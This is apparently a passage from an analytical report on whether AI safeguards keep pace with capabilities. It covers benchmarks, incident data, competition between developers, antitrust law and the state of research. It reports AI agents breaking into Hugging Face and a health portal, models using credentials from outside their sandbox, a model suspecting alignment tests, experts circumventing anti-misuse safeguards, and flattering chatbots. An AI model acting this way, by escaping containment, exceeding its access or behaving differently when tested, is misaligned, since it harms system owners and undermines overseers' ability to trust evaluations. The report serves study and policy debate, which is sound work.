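Performance inside AI companies also lags behind the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work improved at the same rate of tenfold a year, OpenAI's 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that between June and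 October 2026, but four months is too short to establish a trend.

Results on checkable tasks matter more for safeguards than for predictions about jobs. Breaking into a computer has a clear measure of success, so this dangerous ability probably improves at closer to the fast rate. The ability to persuade a government or run a company may improve at the slower rate.

### What the AI Index reports about safeguards

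In its *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI tried to track safeguards across the whole field and found that the data needed to follow fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. One reason is that companies rarely publish comparable results. The report checks whether the developers of seven leading models had published results for nine common tests of ability and nine of safety or responsibility. They had published 36 of the 63 possible results on ability and 5 of the 63 on safety or responsibility. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the safety or responsibility tests.

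Stanford HAI points out that developers run safety tests internally but do not report them in a common form. Some tests are also hard to standardise, since a fairness measure that suits hiring software may make no sense for medical diagnosis. Outsiders can therefore compare few safety results across models, and they cannot judge from the missing results how safe the models are.

Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, also fell. They rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index rather than reduced disclosure, because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

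Other figures in the report improved. In a survey of businesses outside China, the share with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year. The average score for how fully businesses had put responsible AI practices in place rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale. These figures measure effort, and New York's hiring audits show that a company's paperwork can contain very little information about its software.

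The report also describes how xAI deliberately relaxed the filters on its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Grok then produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler until the company intervened. Developers seldom make their models less capable, but they can switch off a safeguard quickly, so safeguards do not improve as steadily as abilities.

### Why incident counts are hard to read

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The count combines three things:

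reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported.

The database doesn't show whether each use of AI became more or less likely to cause harm in 2025. If AI use doubled that year and journalists reported the same share of harms, each use was about 22% less likely to cause harm, despite the higher count. If use grew by only 20%, each use was about 29% more likely to cause harm.

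The share of incidents that get reported can also change. A reporter who has covered one chatbot death will look for others, and a company that installs better monitoring will find more problems. Stanford HAI also compares the AI Incident Database with a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor uses software to search news in many languages. It averaged 326 incidents a month in the half-year to January 2026, nearly as many as the database recorded in all of 2025. Both show a sharp rise, but both depend on the news, so a change in what journalists choose to cover would affect both.

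Surveys of organisations don't depend on news coverage, but they share the other problems. In the same business survey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This could mean that AI caused more trouble, that these organisations used it more, or that their staff became better at noticing incidents.

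### Evidence that safeguards are improving

Tests of particular behaviours give a clearer picture because researchers can repeat them on each new model. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and records how often they use passwords or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

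Protection against misuse has also improved. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. That is a roughly fortyfold increase, faster than the growth in time horizons. However, the experts eventually got past the protections of every system they tested, and these improvements do not protect downloadable models.

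The sandbox result is harder to interpret because suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases.

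A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. But if suspicion makes it more careful, the true rate of unsafe behaviour is above 3.1%, and some of the fall from 39% comes from a better ability to recognise tests. Researchers can investigate this by making tests more realistic, changing the model's internal activity to reduce its suspicion, or checking records of real use.

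### Injuries per mile

Driverless cars are an example of a better measure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

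Unlike an incident count, this figure measures a real harm, divides it by the amount of use and compares the result with what would happen without AI. If Waymo doubled its fleet, the number of crashes would probably rise, but the rate per mile would show whether the cars had become safer. The measure is possible because cars record their mileage and US regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles.

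The comparison is still limited, because Waymo did the analysis itself and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. An injury rate also misses dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, so these events would not have changed its injury rate.

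Few other uses of AI have a similar measure. For hiring software, the equivalent would be how many qualified applicants it wrongly rejects per thousand, compared with how many human recruiters wrongly reject. For chatbots, it might be how many users in distress come to harm per million, compared with similar people who do not use a chatbot. Employers and chatbot companies have some of the necessary records, but most are not required to calculate these rates.

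### Why the two sides have no common unit

Even with better data, nobody could subtract the progress of safeguards from the progress of abilities. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no interval scale, on which each extra unit always means the same amount of change. Temperature has such a scale, because a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. Fithian's result shows that the time horizon does not, since one tenfold increase can be much harder to achieve than another.

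How fast safety seems to improve also depends on the measure. In Anthropic's sandbox, safe behaviour rose from 61% to 96.9%, which made it 1.6 times as common. Unsafe behaviour fell by 36 percentage points and became about 12.6 times rarer. All three comparisons are correct, so someone can choose the one that makes safeguards look fast or slow. A time horizon can also keep doubling, but a rate of safe behaviour cannot pass 100%, so a chart of both would show safeguards falling behind even if they were nearly perfect.

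Some safety tests largely measure a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of dozens of models a single score for general ability, then checked how closely the models' safety test results followed that score. Many followed it closely, including results on tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present the resulting rise in its safety scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

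Users benefit if better models make fewer false statements, but a safety gain that comes from greater ability cannot show that safeguards are keeping up, because the score would have risen without any safety work. In the same analysis, some measures of bias and of harmful ways of pursuing a goal had little connection with general ability or worsened as it rose, and more capable models knew more that would help someone build a weapon. Progress in these areas depends on deliberate effort, so they better indicate how fast safeguards improve.

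The UK institute's test is more informative because it measures a protection against one particular danger by the hours an expert needs to defeat it. A similar test for AI agents could measure how often the best available model escapes the best available containment. If that rate fell while models improved, containment would be improving faster than the models' ability to escape it.

### Does adoption set the pace of harm?

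All these comparisons assume that harm grows with what AI can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it depends more on use. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, each of which has its own speed limit. They expect AI to be transformative, as electricity and the internet were, but they think its large economic and social effects will take decades. If harm followed the same path, tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would be much less alarming, because institutions could adapt as use spread.

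Hiring software fits this account well, because the number of people a biased program harms depends on how many employers buy it. Adoption also explains much of the harm from chatbots, but chatbots spread in a few years rather than decades, partly because they are cheap or free and people can try one without reorganising an office or retraining staff.

The Hugging Face breach fits badly with the idea that slow adoption delays harm. The research model behind most of it was unreleased, so the harm didn't depend on adoption outside the company. A weaker model would probably have failed to break into such a well-defended system. Developers use their newest models as soon as they have them, so this kind of danger can grow as fast as the models' abilities.

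Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people and organisations were still in control. OpenAI's weak precautions and missed warnings support their view that the behaviour of organisations deserves as much attention as the model. But the break-in came about two months after the first known unauthorised message, which does not support the view that institutions have decades to adapt.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November after the breach. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society. But they now put more weight on preparing for turbulence, call resilience the most neglected defence, and want evidence on whether AI could speed up its own development. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of very rapid progress and did not try to plan for them.

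The restated claim is about the transformation of society, but most harms require much less change than that. A spreading pathogen or a break-in at a hospital can result from one capable system that one person or company fails to contain. Adopting AI slowly delays the harm an organisation's own systems could do, but not the harm other people's systems could do. The Australian health portal that an OpenAI agent breached in June 2026 was exposed whether or not its operators used AI.

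## Why safeguards fall behind

The operators of the Australian health portal had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent that broke into it. Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an externality. Externalities and competition between developers are the most common explanation for why safeguards trail AI. Other explanations are that outsiders cannot see enough of AI systems, that research on people is slow, that its findings rarely reach policymakers, and that much of it depends on money from the AI industry.

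### Externalities and competition

A developer that pays for only part of the harm it causes will skip some precautions whose benefits to society exceed their cost, even if it has no competitors. Competition makes caution more expensive, because if a developer delays a new model for another month of testing, customers who would otherwise have waited can switch to another company and stay there.

Safety research also benefits people who do not pay for it. A developer that publishes a better way to contain agents makes its competitors' agents safer too. The developer pays the whole cost of the research but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to do too little of it.

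### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of competitive pressure in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and has an ability *c* drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can improve its chances of winning by cutting precautions. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

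A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut its own precautions.

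A small cut of size *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already wins one race in *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. In the example, *s* is 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5. Half of all races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both would have done twice as well with full precautions, but neither can get there by acting alone.

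The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | Winner's average safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| Five teams instead of two | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Ability matters twice as much (*µ* = 2) | 1 | 0% |
| Each team knows its own ability | 0.33 | 67% |
| Each team knows both teams' abilities | 0.33 | 67% |

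Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay in the race, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes more risks to stay ahead. AI companies publish test scores with every new model, so they know roughly where their rivals stand. But if teams could also check one another's safety levels, they could agree to raise them together, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a way out of the race.

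The model assumes a single finish line and a winner who takes everything. Real developers release new models every few months, copy one another and stay in business after losing a round. They also face regulators, lawsuits and customers, which the model leaves out. The model shows how sensible teams could end up in a dangerous race, but it doesn't show that AI companies are in one.

### Developers' calls to slow down

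In April 2025 OpenAI added to its main safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. This is close to the behaviour in the model, where one team's cut to safety gives the others a reason to follow.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said "intense competitive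 pressure" discourages companies from slowing down alone. The article also describes two obstacles to slowing down together: roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and American companies and policymakers fear that China would take the lead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposed three steps:

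1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His prediction that safeguards would improve with more time depends on developers using that time for safety work.

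The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day. Their agreement is useful evidence, since they know the pressures on their companies better than outsiders do. But blaming competition is also convenient for them, because it makes their choices look forced. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Slowing down would hurt the leading company less than a rival trying to catch up.

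Surveys by the Pew Research Center have repeatedly found that far more Americans are mainly concerned about the growing use of AI than are mainly excited about it, so a lack of public concern does not seem to be what holds safeguards back. But people can be concerned without caring enough to change their vote, so their concern puts only limited pressure on politicians.

### The antitrust lawsuit

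On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow development, mostly through their public statements on 12 September. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. They argue that the agreement cheats customers because slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

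The plaintiffs object to private agreements that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer also argues that such agreements are dangerous in themselves because they leave safety to profit-seeking companies. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, automatically and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers ban competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

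The legal risk of a pause depends on its design, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Its example is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes when the developers have reduced the danger to an agreed level. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A more binding commitment carries more risk but gives developers more assurance that their competitors will pause too.

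Competition thus puts a developer that slows down alone at a disadvantage, while agreeing with rivals to slow down carries antitrust risk. Ten months earlier, Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action might deter developers from testing models jointly, sharing information or pooling resources. It is less clear whether this fear has deterred them. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the work did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

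A waiver would be hard to get from Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the industry, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Regulators could act without Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Another Lawfare article proposes that they issue new ones saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. New guidelines would reduce the risk of a government case, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

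### When competition helps safety

In a second essay published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition drives a race to the bottom but describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This evidence is one chief executive's recollections. Amodei also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

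The Civitas Institute, a policy institute at the University of Texas, argues that too little competition is the greater danger, because a company with no rivals can charge more for worse products and has less reason to serve society's interests. Its example is Western Union, which absorbed its telegraph competitors.

Both arguments are plausible for faults that customers notice and dislike. A company that sells an unreliable agent will lose business to one that sells a better one. But users in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the flattering chatbot, so competition for users would make flattery more common. Customers also can't tell from a chatbot's answers how well the company that developed it contains the agents that the company is testing.

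Competition between developers also explains little about safeguards that public bodies run, though it is a good explanation for haste at the frontier developers. New York's enforcement agency missed violations that state auditors found in the same companies' records, and Canadian departments had published only a handful of assessments by 2024. Neither the agency nor the departments were trying to get a product to market.

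### What outside researchers cannot see

Anyone with an account can send requests to a commercial model and study its answers. Much of what a safety researcher needs lies elsewhere:

- **Records of use.** A trial can show that flattery makes people less willing to apologise, but only the company knows how many users get flattering advice.
- **Internal models.** The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale.
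- **Training methods and data.** Gao and colleagues could not confirm why newer models favoured Black applicants, because they saw only the answers.
- **Versions without safeguards.** Researchers need these to measure the most help a model could give someone building a weapon.

Open models, whose weights researchers can download, remove some of these obstacles. Kirk and colleagues could adjust a chatbot's warmth because they had its weights, but an experiment on an open model does not show how the most popular chatbots behave.

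Even tests on public models carry a risk for researchers. Checking whether a chatbot will help a user plan a crime means asking it to, which usually breaks the company's terms. Software cannot easily distinguish the researcher from a criminal, so the company may close the account and end the study. The US-based Social Science Research Council describes a study by Harrington of how several leading companies handle this. The study compared their access programmes, enforcement and appeals procedures, and arrangements for reporting faults, and recommended policy changes.

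In 2024 the computer scientist Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for such research. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and reported faults responsibly, and not to close their accounts. The promise not to close accounts may matter more. Researchers had already asked for an exemption from a US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. The Librarian of Congress refused later in 2024, on the advice of officials who thought the main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms rather than that law.

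A safe harbour needs someone to decide who counts as a researcher. Criminals will claim protection if anyone can, and a company that makes the decision itself can turn away its critics. The EU's Digital Services Act gives this decision to national regulators. Researchers apply to a regulator for internal data from a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data or propose another way to meet the request.

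These rules for internal data took effect in October 2025. The act also lets researchers collect public data from these services. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social media company X €120 million, partly for obstructing such collection. However, the act covers platforms and search engines rather than AI models, so researchers have no such right to a companion chatbot's records unless the service qualifies as a platform or search engine.

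Embedded evaluators could see much more than researchers with a legal right to data. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and wants them to report incidents and examine how companies train models as well as the finished products. Anthropic had begun working with them by November, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But a voluntary arrangement depends on the company's continued consent, while a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor. Evaluators who check whether a company keeps its safety promises may also have little time to study how its products affect lonely teenagers.

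For some harms, there is good evidence that safeguards fall behind because of a lack of access. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's records to explain the bias in the health-care software, and the manufacturer then worked with them to reduce it. But lack of access cannot explain every failure. OpenAI had complete access to its own systems and still took about a week after the break-in to discover that its agents were responsible.

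### Why research on people is slow

The best evidence on this cause comes from the survey that Bo and colleagues published in August 2026. Of the 93 respondents, 32 did mainly technical research, 26 did mainly sociotechnical research, 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on ethical and philosophical questions. They rated how much various barriers had affected their research on people, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

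| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Ethics rules | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

Interviews with 17 researchers explain the first two ratings. One researcher had designed a neuroscience experiment on how people work with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. These figures exaggerate the usual difference, because the lower one almost certainly excludes salaries and neuroscience experiments are unusually expensive. Still, a laboratory with a small budget can afford the computational paper but not the experiment.

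The time it takes also discourages research on people. One researcher said that a colleague who ran large studies of people wanted to go back to benchmarks, which give a good result within a few months. Other interviewees had lost time to ethics approval and to volunteers who lied about their qualifications. In every discipline, respondents valued research on people more than they practised it. They preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies, but one interviewee said that a field study might take ten times as long and include fewer people.

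Researchers' attitudes are also part of the reason safeguards fall behind. In a survey, researchers rated the usefulness of ways to study four risks, from the loss of human skills to human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers rated methods that study people, such as testing a safeguard on users, 0.74 points higher than methods such as building an automated benchmark. Technical researchers preferred studying people too, but by 0.32 points less. They also worked with other disciplines less often and were less sure how to do such studies.

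Some of their doubts are reasonable. Several interviewees, including supporters of this kind of research, thought many existing experiments were badly designed. Respondents of all kinds also saw less benefit in studying people when the harm lay in the future, which makes sense because nobody can run a trial of a system that does not exist. Other obstacles had little to do with scientific merit. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared only about benchmark scores, presented sociotechnical work as ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studying people because she feared colleagues would dismiss it as women's work.

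Bo and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI and through their own contacts. More than 90% were in North America or Europe, and about 71% worked in universities. Industry researchers were underrepresented, although companies have the most influence on AI systems. Sceptics of research on people were probably underrepresented too. The ratings record only what researchers believe is holding them back. Almost anyone would report lacking time and money, and the survey cannot show how many more studies the respondents would complete if they had both.

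Two of the largest trials suggest that money and staff make a difference. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped run both Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments and Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of warm chatbots. But more trials would not be enough, because most existing ones have changed neither products nor laws. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", adding a few human participants to make a weak study look rigorous. Funders who simply required research on people could get more human-washing.

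### From research to policy

Social scientists have long asked governments to use more of their work. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) argues that technical assessments alone are not enough to govern AI, because a system's effects depend on who runs it and where. People who agree often advise researchers to translate their findings into plain language for officials.

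*Troubling translation* (Meyer et al., 2025) questions that advice using two case studies. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium brought together more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to advise a government institute on testing and standards. The Public Technology Leadership Collaborative connects researchers with public officials. The case studies suggest that clear writing matters less than working relationships between researchers and officials. The paper also recommends using existing official channels that many academics do not know about.

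This fits how safeguards have spread. OpenAI employees worked on Fang and colleagues' trial of emotional reliance, and the company later made emotional reliance part of its standard tests. But two cases cannot show how much relationships matter in general. Three of the four authors work at Data & Society, which runs the second programme, so they were partly assessing their own institution.

Relationships also depend on who is in office. President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In March 2025, under President Trump, new instructions to the consortium's members dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and added the reduction of "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.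 Researchers who study discrimination or emotional harm lost much of their reason to take part, however well they knew the staff.

The US government was also cutting funding for social science. In March 2025 the Department of Defense ended the Minerva programme, which paid university social scientists to study security. From April the National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,000 grants, and it named work on misinformation and diversity among its targets. Courts later restored some of the grants. Few of them were for AI safety, but the cuts may have a larger indirect effect, because researchers who lose a grant also lose the assistants and data they would have used for later projects on AI.

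Safeguards were already behind before January 2025, so political decisions made since then cannot explain the earlier lag. New York's audit law was struggling in 2023, and Irving and Askell were asking for social scientists in 2019. One older problem is a lack of evidence. A governance specialist told Bo and colleagues that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". Officials cannot use findings that nobody has produced, however good their relations with researchers.

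### Dependence on industry money

When public funding shrinks, a larger share of the remaining research depends on AI companies. Critics say this biases what the public learns. The same governance specialist said that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business interest in making their models look robust, and that people trust it because they assume the companies employ the best scientists. Bo and colleagues cite a paper that compares the technology industry's support for universities to the tobacco industry's.

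Industry money could bias research if a company influences results, for instance by withholding a study that embarrasses it. It could also influence which questions researchers ask, without anyone altering a result. Bo and colleagues think large companies concentrated until very recently on what their models can do and paid less attention to how people use them. They add that industry papers tend to attract more citations than university papers, which would spread those priorities. Grants from companies and governments can also narrow the questions researchers study. OpenAI, in its grants for controlling very capable systems, and the UK AI Security Institute, in its alignment programme, both mainly sought technical proposals.

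Defenders reply that companies have data and skilled staff that nobody else can match. OpenAI helped run the trial that linked heavy use of its own chatbot with loneliness, a finding unfavorable to the company. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that prejudice is mutual, because some people in AI safety think traditional universities have produced little good work.

The charge is easier to support for the choice of research questions than for false results. Researchers could test the claim about false results as they have in medicine, where a large review found that studies paid for by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions more often than independent ones. The same comparison for AI would require researchers to disclose who funded them, and Bo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require this disclosure. They also suggest that non-profit organisations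 hold companies' data and share it with academics under independent ethical review, so that researchers wouldn't need the company's approval for each study.
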